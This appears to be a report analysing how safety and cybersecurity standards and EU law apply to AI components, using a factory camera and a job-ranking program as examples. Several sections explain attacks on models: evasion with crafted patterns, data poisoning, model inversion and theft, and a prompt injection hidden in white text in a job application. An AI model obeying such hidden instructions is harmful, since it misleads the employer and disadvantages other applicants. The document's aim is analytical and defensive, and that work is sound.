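The hourly limits are also very strict for image recognition. If ten people an hour approach the press, one miss in a million hours is one miss in ten million approaches. A camera that missed one person in ten thousand would fail once every thousand hours, a hundred times as often as even SIL 1 allows. Its hardware could still pass the standard's calculation, which covers only random hardware failures.

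### What changes when the component is learned

A light curtain, a conventional protective device, must stop the machine if anything interrupts a beam. Engineers can trace this simple requirement to the circuit or code that implements it and to the test that checks it. Nobody can write a comparable requirement defining which arrangements of pixels show a person. ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains that the training data developers choose and the formula that scores the model's errors during training take the place of a specification. A tester can therefore check the model against examples, but not against a complete statement of what it should do.

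The training data also make it hard to fix one problem at a time. In conventional safety software, each protective measure addresses an identified hazard, and engineers usually design the measures so that they can verify each one separately. If the camera's developers find that it misses kneeling workers, they can add pictures of kneeling workers and retrain the model. But retraining can change any of the model's learned parameters, which may also change how it treats people on ladders, so the developers have to test everything again.

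Conventional measures of test coverage don't help much with neural networks. Almost every image passes through the same lines of arithmetic, so testing with a single photograph can execute nearly all the code. The network's behaviour depends on the numbers it learned in training, and running a line once reveals little about them.

A model can also become unsafe without changing. ISO/IEC use the term "data drift" for cases where the inputs in use come to differ from those in training, for example because the factory has installed new lamps. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes. Their example is a model that uses a distance sensor to judge whether an operator is far enough from a machine. If somebody increases the machine's speed, the same distance may no longer be safe. Retraining can correct for drift, but it brings back the problem of verifying the new version.

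### Hazards without a fault

The car industry faced part of this problem early, because driver assistance depends on cameras and radar. ISO 26262 covers faults, but a car's camera can work as designed and still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". ISO (2022) defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which can be gaps in the specification or limits to the system's performance.

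The evidence is a reasoned argument supported by analysis and tests. The manufacturer looks for situations that could trigger a dangerous response, tests the system in them, and then argues that the remaining risk, including from situations nobody has thought of, is acceptably low. The contents list in ISO's preview includes an evaluation of the residual risk, a recommendation on release, and observation of vehicles in operation. ISO presents the document as an argument framework with guidance. It contains no figure for the share of pedestrians that a model must detect, and the manufacturer sets the criteria. The 2022 text is still in force, but ISO has approved work on a second edition to replace it.

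ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this thinking to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates the charge in a car's battery, explains how ISO/PAS 8800 fits with the older standards. Engineers break down the safety requirements for the vehicle function, as under ISO 26262, and assign some of them to the AI system. If the AI system cannot meet them, the engineers may have to revise the safety concept of the system around it.

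The developer must build an assurance argument from the AI system's safety-related properties and how that system was made. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended starting points for the AI safety requirements, including the range of inputs the system will receive, a safety analysis of the system, and insufficiencies discovered in operation. The paper applies these starting points to a module that detects whether an automated vehicle is inside the area where it is allowed to drive itself.

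ISO/PAS 8800 comes closer than ISO 21448 to a numerical performance requirement for the model. The contents list of ISO's 2024 draft includes a section called "Metrics, measurements and threshold design", which suggests that developers design the thresholds themselves. For the factory camera, a developer could start from a tolerable rate of one injury in a million hours. If ten people an hour approach the press, and one miss in a hundred leads to an injury, the model may miss at most one person in 100,000. Somebody could test this performance requirement, but it depends on the developer's estimates. If one miss in ten leads to an injury, the limit falls to one person in a million.

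Developers of neural networks can also expect limited help from ISO's specification, because its published scope covers the principles of established kinds of machine learning but does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. The Serbian catalogue has listed the specification as due for revision since 10 February 2026.

### Three classes of AI technology

Outside the car industry, the main document is TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. Its most influential idea is a classification of AI technology by how far existing functional safety standards apply to it. Class I is technology that developers can build and review entirely under those standards, such as a simple formula whose parameters an engineer chose by hand. For Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can reduce the risk enough. For Class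 III, no known methods can reduce the risk enough.

One product can contain components of different classes. ISO/IEC place the program libraries that run a neural network in Class I, because engineers can review them like other code, while a deep learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III. The boundary between Classes II and III matters most to a manufacturer, but the report doesn't define it very precisely. A model belongs in Class II if its developers can identify suitable properties and the methods to achieve them, so its class depends partly on how convincing an assessor finds the developers' case.

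The evidence for a Class II component covers three stages: acquiring the data, learning from them, and producing outputs. At each stage, the developers choose desirable properties, then methods to achieve them, then acceptance criteria for judging whether the system is good enough. These criteria may include numerical thresholds, for example for the model's uncertainty, but the report gives no values. An overall argument has to connect the criteria to a general principle of acceptable risk, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable or being at least as safe overall as the existing system.

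ISO/IEC describe two ways to verify a learned model. Engineers can analyse the finished model until they understand its behaviour, and could then treat it as Class I, but ISO/IEC consider this generally harder. They can also judge the model indirectly, from how its developers built it. As with conventional software, this second method relies on rigorous development in place of a measured failure rate, but there is less experience of applying it to learned models.

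A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this material into requirements. According to the proposal on BSI's website, it is needed because the general functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. DIN's catalogue still lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project. The abstract for Part 1 covers processes, methods and architectures and says that readers should use it alongside existing functional safety standards, but mentions no target for a model's error rate. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC entry in the Serbian catalogue.

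The delay matters because the third edition of IEC 61508 relies on this series. Under the 2025 draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the standard applies to Class I technology, and to Class II only together with the additional requirements of TS 22440. The draft software part was less clear, since its scope appears to include Class III as well. The final vote on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's summary of the changes includes a clarified scope on AI and references to external guidance. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Manufacturers may therefore get the new general standard before the AI requirements that go with it.

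### The camera under these documents

The camera's model makes an automatic decision inside a safety function, which is the most demanding use in TR 5469. If the model is in Class III, the report offers no way to justify this use. If it is in Class II, the maker needs the kind of argument about data, training and testing described above, and has to set the maximum share of people the model may miss. The two vehicle documents don't formally apply in a factory, but their method can be used there. The maker would list steam, low sun, boxes and unusual postures as possible triggers and test each one.

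A claim that such a camera "has SIL 2" may mislead a buyer. According to BSI's draft scope, the standard gives no final SIL for part of a safety function, because the level belongs to the complete function. Under the same draft, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, including Class III. A claim about the processor could therefore be correct without indicating how often the model overlooks people.

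The safest design may be to take the model out of the safety function. A light curtain could stop the press whenever anything crosses it, while the camera watches a wider area and slows the press as people come near, so that the curtain has to act less often. TR 5469 assigns a less critical category to AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, provided that the AI's failure does not determine whether the risk is acceptable. The camera's errors would delay production, and engineers could use conventional methods to show that the curtain works.

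The drawback of this solution is that a light curtain cannot distinguish a worker from a pallet, which may be why the factory wanted a camera. The camera may also no longer be a safety component under the AI Act if its only remaining purpose is to avoid unnecessary stops and its failure endangers nobody.

Where the factory needs the model's judgement, a conventional supervisory function can at least limit the damage, for example by stopping the press when the image becomes too dark or blurred. Human supervision is less dependable. ISO/IEC give the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because they don't know there is black ice on the road and can't see why the car is going so slowly.

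### Deliberate attackers

Functional safety developed around accidents, and its standards still leave most of the work on attackers to others.

| Document | Treatment of deliberate attackers |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508, third edition | Requires attention to them in the hazard and risk analysis, and refers to security standards for protection |
| ISO 21448 | Excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of a feature |
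| ISO/PAS 8800 | Scope concerns insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Discusses evasion and poisoning, without requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, in draft | Includes "general considerations" on how security threats can affect safety |

The requirement in IEC 61508 has some practical value because a maker who follows it would have to consider whether somebody might wear a pattern that hides them from the camera. If a security assessment finds a threat reasonably foreseeable, BSI's draft requires the maker to take measures throughout development and use. But the standard doesn't specify how to make a model resist the pattern, or how to test whether it does. ISO's vehicle standard has a broader exclusion, but still covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

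ISO/IEC TR 5469 has the most detailed discussion of attacks on models. It reports that researchers have misled models with stickers on physical objects, and that an attack designed for one model often works on others. It describes defences, such as training on inputs crafted to mislead the model, but cites cases in which several of them failed. It recommends that developers first assess how an attack would affect functional safety, then decide how much protection is appropriate.

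ISO/IEC say that developers can sometimes omit protection if the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers. This part of the advice fits the factory poorly, because it would cover the worker who fools the camera to avoid the stops, although his shortcut is foreseeable misuse under Guide 51. The exemption makes more sense for someone experimenting with their own equipment than for an employee under pressure to work faster.

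ISO/IEC also separate attacks on the software from attacks on what the model has learned. An input that crashes the program or takes control of it is a familiar security problem, for which they refer developers to established standards such as IEC 62443, on industrial systems, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security management. A crafted pattern makes the model give the wrong answer while the program runs normally. They conclude that following the existing standards for conventional systems is not sufficient for that kind of attack.

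## What general cybersecurity standards cover, and where they stop

The main security standards for conventional systems set requirements for an organisation, an industrial plant or a product.

### Organisations, industrial plants and evaluated products

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security. The organisation decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to its information, chooses protective measures (called controls) and regularly checks that they work. An annex lists 93 controls for areas such as access rights, backups and suppliers, and the organisation must justify any it omits. ISO/IEC 27002 gives guidance on implementing each control.

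The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified companies can protect the same kind of file very differently. As with ISO 9001, the certificate covers the organisation, so it doesn't show how the factory camera responds to a jacket with a crafted pattern.

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, with separate parts for plant operators, system integrators and component makers. Engineers divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control the connections between them. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4, based on the expected attacker. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means. Level 3 assumes sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 adds extensive resources. The levels include a rough threat model, a statement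 of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. They resemble the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, but they don't correspond to any rate of successful attacks.

ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria, sets out how to evaluate individual products. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which defines the product's boundaries, the threats it should resist and the functions that resist them. An independent laboratory then examines the design, tests those functions and tries to break in. Evaluators rate the difficulty of an attack by adding up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. The product fails if they find a workable attack at or below the claimed level of difficulty.

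This comes closer to an acceptance criterion than anything in the other two standards. But the certificate covers only what the security target includes. A laboratory could certify the camera's encryption without testing whether the camera recognises people.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and its first standards

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 makes security a legal condition for selling most connected hardware and software. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks, then meet whichever of thirteen requirements are relevant. The requirements include secure default settings, access control, encryption, protection against tampering, and the absence of known exploitable vulnerabilities when the product goes on sale.

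Eight more requirements cover how manufacturers handle vulnerabilities. They must keep a list of the product's software components, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and tell users about the fixes. This support must last at least five years, unless the product will be in use for less time. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

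The act sets several deadlines but gives no figure for the attacks a product must withstand. It requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", wording close to that of Article 15 of the AI Act. In July 2026 the European Commission published non-binding guidance on the act with 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that manufacturers may not judge the appropriate level by their own risk tolerance or by cost. That is stricter than ISO/IEC 27001. If the available measures cannot deal with a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

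The first standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, EN 40000-1-1 and EN 40000-1-2, appeared on 18 November 2026. They set general principles for managing security from a product's design until it goes out of use, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Standards for particular kinds of product will add detailed requirements, and more than 30 standards are in preparation in total. The draft scope of EN 40000-1-2 in DIN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025) expressly excludes activities specific to a product category. A camera maker can use the standard to organise a risk assessment, but will need another source for a test of the camera's AI model. The standard also creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

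The product standards will be more concrete. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists the categories for which ETSI started its approval process in August, including browsers, routers, password managers, smart home security systems and connected toys. Several of the drafts require modern cryptography, secure default settings, a component list and updates after sale. None of the 17 categories is specifically for AI systems, although a home security camera may well contain a trained model.

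### Cars and medical devices

Sector rules for cybersecurity follow a similar pattern. UN Regulation 155, which is part of the EU's vehicle approval rules, requires a car manufacturer to obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system. The manufacturer must also show, for each vehicle type, that it has identified the risks, dealt with them and tested the measures. An annex lists threats, such as falsified messages to the vehicle, with matching countermeasures.

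Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate the damage each threat could do to safety, finances, operation and privacy, and how feasible the attack is. They combine the two ratings into a risk value and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

A sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign would score badly on both ratings, since a missed stop can kill and stickers are cheap. The method can therefore identify this threat if somebody on the team thinks of it, but they may not, because the sign is not part of the car and the attacker never touches the vehicle's electronics. Even if they do, the standard prescribes no particular technical solution, so the engineers have to decide how reliably the car should read a sign with a sticker on it.

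A US law passed in 2022 requires makers of connected medical devices to submit a plan for monitoring and addressing vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, provide updates and patches, and supply a list of software components. They must patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle and critical ones as soon as possible. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that mentions poisoning and evasion among the threats to consider but sets no limit on how often such attacks may succeed.

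### The argument that AI is software

Anyone who thinks these documents are enough for AI can make a respectable case in four steps:

1. An AI system is software that runs on ordinary computers.
2. General security standards apply to all software, because they require a risk assessment and do not depend on a particular technology.
3. A proper risk assessment includes every relevant threat, so it will include attacks on models.
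4. For each threat, the manufacturer can choose a measure that reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and can show that the measure works.

If all four are true, a separate security standard for AI would mostly require security teams to learn new vocabulary for work they already do.

ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Guidance on using ISO and IEC standards in a cybersecurity framework* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 27001 as a well-proven way for any organisation to take a risk-based approach. According to the guidance's free preview, organisations can benefit from such an approach without a full set of detailed instructions. Recital 51 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act includes data poisoning and adversarial attacks among the risks that the manufacturer of a high-risk AI system should assess.

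The first two steps are sound. A model's weights, its learned parameters, are part of the product, and the manufacturer has to protect them even though they are numbers rather than program code.

The claim that a proper assessment will find every threat is true almost by definition, but real assessors miss threats they have never heard of. A good checklist can largely solve that problem, and ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft prEN 18282 are partly meant to provide one. The claim that the manufacturer can always choose a measure and show that it works is harder to defend, because it holds for some attacks but not others.

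### Stolen weights, tampered files and exposed interfaces

General cybersecurity standards cover many attacks on AI systems. For example, a model's weights are stored in files. To stop someone from copying them, the company restricts access, encrypts the files, records who opens them and watches for unusually large transfers. ISO/IEC 27002 includes these controls, and they work the same way for a customer database.

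Tampering with a finished model is also a familiar problem. The manufacturer can sign the model file cryptographically, and the camera can reject any file whose signature doesn't match. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, so a downloaded model can carry malware much as an email attachment can, and existing advice about untrusted files applies.

If an engineer leaves the server that runs a model open to the internet without a password, strangers can use it, overload it or read other people's requests. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirements on secure default settings and access control also cover this case well, and engineers can fix the problem without any machine learning theory.

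Such failures deserve a good deal of attention, because an attacker who can log in has no reason to design a clever pattern. A company should secure its server before it worries about evasion.

A thief can also steal a model without copying its files, by sending it many questions and training an imitation on the answers, as in the earlier example of the scan software. Each question may come from a paying customer entitled to ask it. Limiting the number of questions makes this slower and more expensive, but the company cannot block the answers without withdrawing the service.

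### Evasion, poisoning and hidden instructions

Conventional controls don't stop the worker in the patterned jacket because he doesn't need access to the system. He has no password and sends no message over the network. Light from his jacket enters the lens normally, and the camera produces a valid image.

IEC 62443 requires components to check the syntax, length and content of inputs that affect an industrial process. Such a check would reject a damaged image file or a sensor reading outside its possible range. But the image of the jacket has the right format and size, and its colours are ordinary. To reject it for its content, the check would have to recognise the person in the picture, which the model has just failed to do.

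A Common Criteria evaluation could include the jacket if the manufacturer named it as a threat in the security target. The laboratory would then search for patterns that hide a person from the camera. But the usual pass-or-fail verdict is poorly suited to this search. If a skilled evaluator with enough time can nearly always find such a pattern, nearly every camera will fail, including one that is far better than its competitors.

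Access controls help against a poisoning attack only when the attacker has to break into the company's storage. If the company collects training pictures from public websites, the attacker can publish poisoned ones there. The company then downloads them itself, stores them securely and signs the finished model. The signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the company signed it, but not whether the model was trained on poisoned pictures.

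A manufacturer may also buy a pre-trained model that somebody has already poisoned. The Cyber Resilience Act requires due diligence on bought components. Under recital 34, this could mean checking for a CE mark, a history of security updates or entries in vulnerability databases, or running additional security tests. The first three checks would probably miss a model that fails to detect people in yellow vests, because its supplier may not know about the problem. Additional tests could reveal it, but only if they happen to include people in yellow vests. The component list has to cover the top-level software components, so it might name the pre-trained model, but the act does not require it to list the training images.

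The third attack affects language models. Suppose an employer uses a program built on such a model to rank job applications, which the AI Act classes as a high-risk use. An applicant adds a line in white text on a white background, telling the program to rank this application first. A human reader doesn't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the text.

The applicant is allowed to upload a document, the file contains no malicious code, and the log correctly records the upload. The Cyber Resilience Act does require manufacturers to protect "commands" against manipulation that the user has not authorised. A lawyer could argue that the hidden line is such a manipulation, and this seems a fair reading. That reading establishes that the manufacturer has a duty, but not how to fulfil it.

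Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed database commands into the fields of web forms. Developers solved it by sending the commands and the form's contents separately, so the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no equally strict separation, because it processes the employer's instructions and the application as one sequence of text. Developers can mark the application as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions in it, which makes the attack succeed less often but does not guarantee that it fails.

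Conventional security can still limit the damage. If an AI agent can read emails but has no permission to send them, a hidden instruction cannot make it forward the user's correspondence by email. Restricting permissions is probably the most useful defence that ordinary security practice offers against this attack. It helps the employer less, because the program's whole purpose is to rank applications, and an attacker who wants to change the ranking doesn't need the program to have any other permissions.

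### Why a patch does not remove the weakness

Security standards mostly treat a vulnerability as a discrete flaw. Suppose the camera's control program reserves space for file names of up to 64 characters and crashes when it receives a longer one. A developer finds the line responsible and adds a length check, and a tester confirms that the program now rejects a 65-character name. The manufacturer then publishes an update, and customers can check whether they have installed it.

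The camera's model uses a very large number of learned parameters to calculate how likely it is that an image shows a person, so its weakness to crafted patterns is not located in any one line of code. Nobody can test every possible image, because even a small colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 values. A tester can, however, estimate how often an attack succeeds across many patterns, distances and kinds of light.

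Retraining the model on a successful pattern usually lowers this rate for similar patterns, but rarely to zero. Suppose each attempt at hiding an instruction in an application succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If retraining halves the chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is still 39 per cent, and the attacker needs an average of 200 attempts for the first success instead of 100. In practice, the defender is often worse off than these figures suggest, because the attempts are not independent. An attacker who has a copy of the model can see which changes bring an attempt closer to success and build on them.

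This makes the Cyber Resilience Act hard to apply. The European Union defines a vulnerability broadly, as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it "under practical operational conditions". Products must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities if the risk assessment shows that this requirement applies.

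A strict reading of these words could keep almost every camera with a trained model off the market, since researchers know that such models in general are susceptible to crafted inputs. If the words cover only specific patterns already shown to work on that product, the manufacturer could retrain the model on those patterns and sell the camera, even if a new search would find others within a day. A sensible reading is somewhere in between and depends on how often attacks succeed and how much effort they take, but the act doesn't specify a threshold.

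The duties after sale raise the same difficulty. The act requires updates so that vulnerabilities are "fixed or mitigated", and "mitigated" allows partial solutions. CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2026), the draft standard on vulnerability handling, likewise covers identifying, managing and mitigating vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. But neither "fixed" nor "mitigated" specifies how far a manufacturer must reduce an attack's success rate before it can treat the vulnerability as resolved. When attackers exploit a vulnerability, the manufacturer's final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. It is unclear whether retraining a model counts as such a measure if it halves the success rate.

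Defenders of the "AI is software" argument can fairly reply that security engineers already work with probabilities. A thief with three tries at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it, and banks accept that risk. Encryption also relies on keys being extremely unlikely, though not impossible, to guess. So a security standard can cover a statistical weakness.

The designer of a PIN can use the number of digits and permitted tries to calculate in advance how likely an attacker is to guess it, but testers can only estimate the camera's error rate using the attacks they know. A better attack next year can raise that rate even though the camera has not changed. General security standards could probably include a limit on successful attacks if they also provided a convincing way to measure them. Without such a measure, a manufacturer can follow every required process and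 still not know whether its model is good enough.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act counts as compliance with Article 15

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, some high-risk AI systems count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. In July 2026 the European Union added a matching provision, Article 42(3), to the AI Act. According to the recitals, the addition makes the existing rule more visible and should not change how the two acts interact.

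The rule has three conditions. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements, and the manufacturer's processes must meet its requirements on handling vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must also demonstrate, in its EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act, "the achievement of the level of cybersecurity protection required under Article 15" of the AI Act. The rule covers only cybersecurity, so the provider must still show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

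Taylor Wessing (2025) states the rule more leniently, implying that compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements is enough. But if the first two conditions were sufficient, the third would have no function. The law firm also argues that the act gives technical content to the AI Act's open-ended concept of cybersecurity. That is partly right, since the requirements on access control, encryption and updates are much more specific than Article 15 of the AI Act.

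The third condition is awkwardly worded, because a declaration of conformity is a short formal document that identifies the product and the manufacturer, states that the product complies with the law and lists the standards used. The European Union's template has no specific entry for Article 15, only a space for "additional information". The simplified version contains little more than a sentence and a web address.

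Adding a sentence to the declaration that asserts the product reaches the level required by Article 15 probably does not satisfy the condition, though the text can be read that way. The declaration must demonstrate that level, and an assertion does not do that. Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act also links the rule to a risk assessment that takes account of poisoning and adversarial attacks. Both that recital and the one on Article 42(3) limit the rule's effect to the Article 15 requirements that the declaration covers.

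The better reading is that the manufacturer must do the work Article 15 requires, keep the risk assessment and test reports in the technical documentation, and base the declaration on them. For the program that ranks job applications, this would include testing it with hidden instructions and explaining why the rate at which they still succeed is acceptable.

On this reading, the rule does not close the gap, because it provides only that a system complies with Article 15 if it reaches the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A harmonised standard under the AI Act, such as prEN 18282 once it is finished and cited, could help define that level. The July 2026 guidance may not settle the matter. Orrick notes that the Commission has left open whether it will later explain how the two acts relate.

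The rule has practical benefits for the manufacturer, which can combine the security risk assessment with the one under the AI Act and generally follows only the AI Act's assessment procedure for both. For most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment, that procedure is a self-assessment. The company that sells the ranking program therefore decides for itself, before sale, whether its declaration demonstrates enough security. A stricter procedure can apply to products that the Cyber Resilience Act lists as important or critical, such as password managers, firewalls and smartcards.

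### Which products can use the rule

A system can benefit from the rule only if both acts apply to it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, motor vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment because they have their own security rules. It also excludes products made exclusively for defence or national security, and spare parts identical to the components they replace.

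Software that runs only on the supplier's computers is generally outside the act too, as Orrick explains, because the user never receives a product. An exception covers remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions. If the employer installs a program on its own computers that sends job applications to a model on the manufacturer's server, the act can cover both the program and the model. It probably covers neither the website nor the model if the employer uses the same model through an ordinary website.

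| System | Cyber Resilience Act applies? | Article 15 applies directly? | Can the provider use the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory camera | Yes, with a data connection | No, machinery is in Section B | No |
| Scan software | No, medical device | Yes | No |
| Pedestrian detection in a car | No, motor vehicle | No, cars are in Section B | No |
| Installed program that ranks job applications | Yes | Yes | Yes |
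| The same service on a website | Generally no | Yes | No |

The camera has been excluded since July 2026, when machinery moved to Section B of Annex I. Its manufacturer must still comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. According to recital 53, compliance could make it easier to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements on protection against corruption and on control systems, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate the overlap. Whether compliance will also help with the new AI requirements for machinery depends on delegated acts the Commission has yet to adopt.

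By contrast, the provider of the scan software will have to show directly under the AI Act that the software resists evasion and poisoning, unless the Commission limits the duties in Article 15.

Even for the installed ranking program, the two laws start to apply on different dates. Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027, and the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply nine days later.

The Cyber Resilience Act also covers some AI products that Article 15 does not. It applies to a general-purpose AI agent that a company sells for users to install on their own computers, because the agent is a software product with a network connection, whether or not it counts as high-risk. The manufacturer will have to assess the risk that a web page or an email contains hidden instructions, and respond when attackers use them. For such an agent, the Cyber Resilience Act may be the main source of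 binding product requirements against this attack, although it sets no limit on how often the attack may succeed.

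## What AI-specific cybersecurity standards add

Standards bodies in Europe and the United States have recently published or drafted several documents on attacks that general security standards cover poorly, such as evasion, poisoning and hidden instructions. The main international standard on these attacks is ISO/IEC 27090.

### ISO/IEC 27090

A working group of the ISO/IEC security subcommittee began the standard in 2022, and ISO and IEC published it on 14 October 2026. The standard only gives guidance. Its scope, which ISS reproduces, covers organisations of every size that develop or use AI systems, so the guidance is meant for both the camera's maker and the factory that bought it, whereas the duties in Article 15 fall on the provider.

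According to the commentary page *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard's main clauses cover ordinary information security, the types of compromise an AI system can suffer, and mitigations. The standard describes at least a dozen attacks, with about a page on each covering its possible consequences and how to detect and mitigate it. This is enough to alert a security team to an attack it had never heard of, which a general risk assessment alone could miss. A page is too short for a full test procedure, but the standard includes a long list of references to the research.

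### The catalogue of attacks

Data poisoning can be hard to notice. An attacker can add pictures of workers in yellow vests, labelled "no person", to the training data, so that the model misses these workers but still works normally for everyone else. If one test picture in 500 shows such a worker, missing every one lowers measured accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which a tester could easily overlook. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself or with a pre-trained component that the camera maker later builds in.

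An evasion attack leaves the model as it is and changes the input. A very simple model shows why this can work. Suppose the camera multiplies each value in an image by a learned weight w, adds up the results, and reports a person if the total is above zero. An attacker who shifts every value by a small amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the total, lowers it by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

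A 640 by 480 colour picture has 921,600 values. If they run from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.004 is about one step of brightness, which people can't normally see. If the weights average 0.001 in size, these shifts still lower the total by about 3.7, so a person who scored 3 is no longer detected. Neural networks are more complicated, but many of them respond to small changes similarly enough for the attack to work. The worker in the patterned jacket can't alter every pixel, so his pattern has to make large, visible changes in one part of the image.

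An attacker can use membership inference to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on, so an unusually confident answer about someone's scan suggests that the scan was one of them. If all the training scans came from cancer patients, the attacker has also learned that person's diagnosis.

Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data. For example, an attacker can start from a random image and keep adjusting it to raise a face recognition model's confidence score for a particular employee. The result may be a rough likeness of that employee's face.

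Stealing a model, whether by copying its weight files or by imitating it, causes no physical harm itself, but it can help someone prepare an attack that does. A thief with a copy of the camera's model can test thousands of patterns on it without anyone noticing.

In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will process, as the applicant did by hiding a line in a job application. The catalogue also includes output injection, in which the model's answer carries harmful commands into the program that receives it. For example, an AI agent might summarise a web page and pass on code that the user's browser then runs.

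An annex maps the attacks to stages of the life cycle and to assets, meaning the things worth protecting. A simplified mapping could look like this:

| Attack | Stage | Asset | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data collection, training | Training data | A way to get examples into the data |
| Model poisoning | Training, purchase of components | Model | Access to a component the developer will use |
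| Evasion | Use | Outputs | Control over part of the input |
| Membership inference | Use | Training data | The record in question and the model's answers |
| Model inversion | Use | Training data | Many answers, or a copy of the model |
| Model theft | Storage, use | Model | Access to the files, or many answers |
| Prompt injection | Use | Outputs, connected programs | A way to get text to the model |

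Such a mapping helps companies divide the work. Only the developer can check the training pictures, but the factory's staff can more easily notice a strange jacket.

### Mitigations that affect one another

The clause on mitigations also covers how they interact with threats and with each other. This matters more for trained models than for most conventional systems, where improving backups rarely weakens password checks. For example, training the camera's model on crafted patterns usually makes it more resistant to similar patterns but may make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. This training can also make membership inference easier, because the model may fit its training pictures more closely.

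Measures against model theft have side effects too. To spot someone copying the model, the provider of the scan software could record all requests, but it would then have to protect a new store of patients' scans. Limiting the number of requests would avoid this problem, though hospitals with many patients might reach the limit.

Another annex covers federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Five hospitals could train the scan software this way by exchanging changes to the model instead of scans. This protects patients' privacy, but nobody outside a hospital can inspect the scans behind its contribution, so one compromised hospital could poison the model for all five.

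### From "failures" to "compromises"

Drafts of ISO/IEC 27090 had "security threats and failures" in the title, while the published version has "security threats and compromises". DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), the German catalogue entry for the final draft, has the new English title, but its German title still contains "Fehlern" (errors or failures).

The new title is more accurate. The commentary on *ISO/IEC 27090* finds that the standard largely disregards natural and accidental causes, such as design flaws, bugs and power problems, so a camera maker needs another document to address the dirty lens. It also finds that the standard largely disregards insiders in the organisations that develop or use AI. The worker who wears a crafted pattern to avoid constant stops is such an insider, and he also fits Article 15(5) poorly. Security standards and the Act's security rules tend not to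 cover his case, which leaves it to machine-safety standards.

The commentary also points out that the standard addresses attacks that concern the owner of an AI system, rather than harm that the system does to others. The standard therefore has little guidance for a company whose network an AI agent has broken into.

### The European draft, prEN 18282

CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee started work on prEN 18282 in October 2024 to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act. Unlike ISO/IEC 27090, it is meant to contain requirements. CEN and CENELEC intend it mainly for organisations in any sector that sell high-risk AI systems or put them into service.

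The European document takes its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090 and extends it to data that a system consults while in use. If the scan software looks up similar past cases in a library before it answers, for example, an attacker's changes to that library count as data poisoning under the European definition, even if the training data are untouched.

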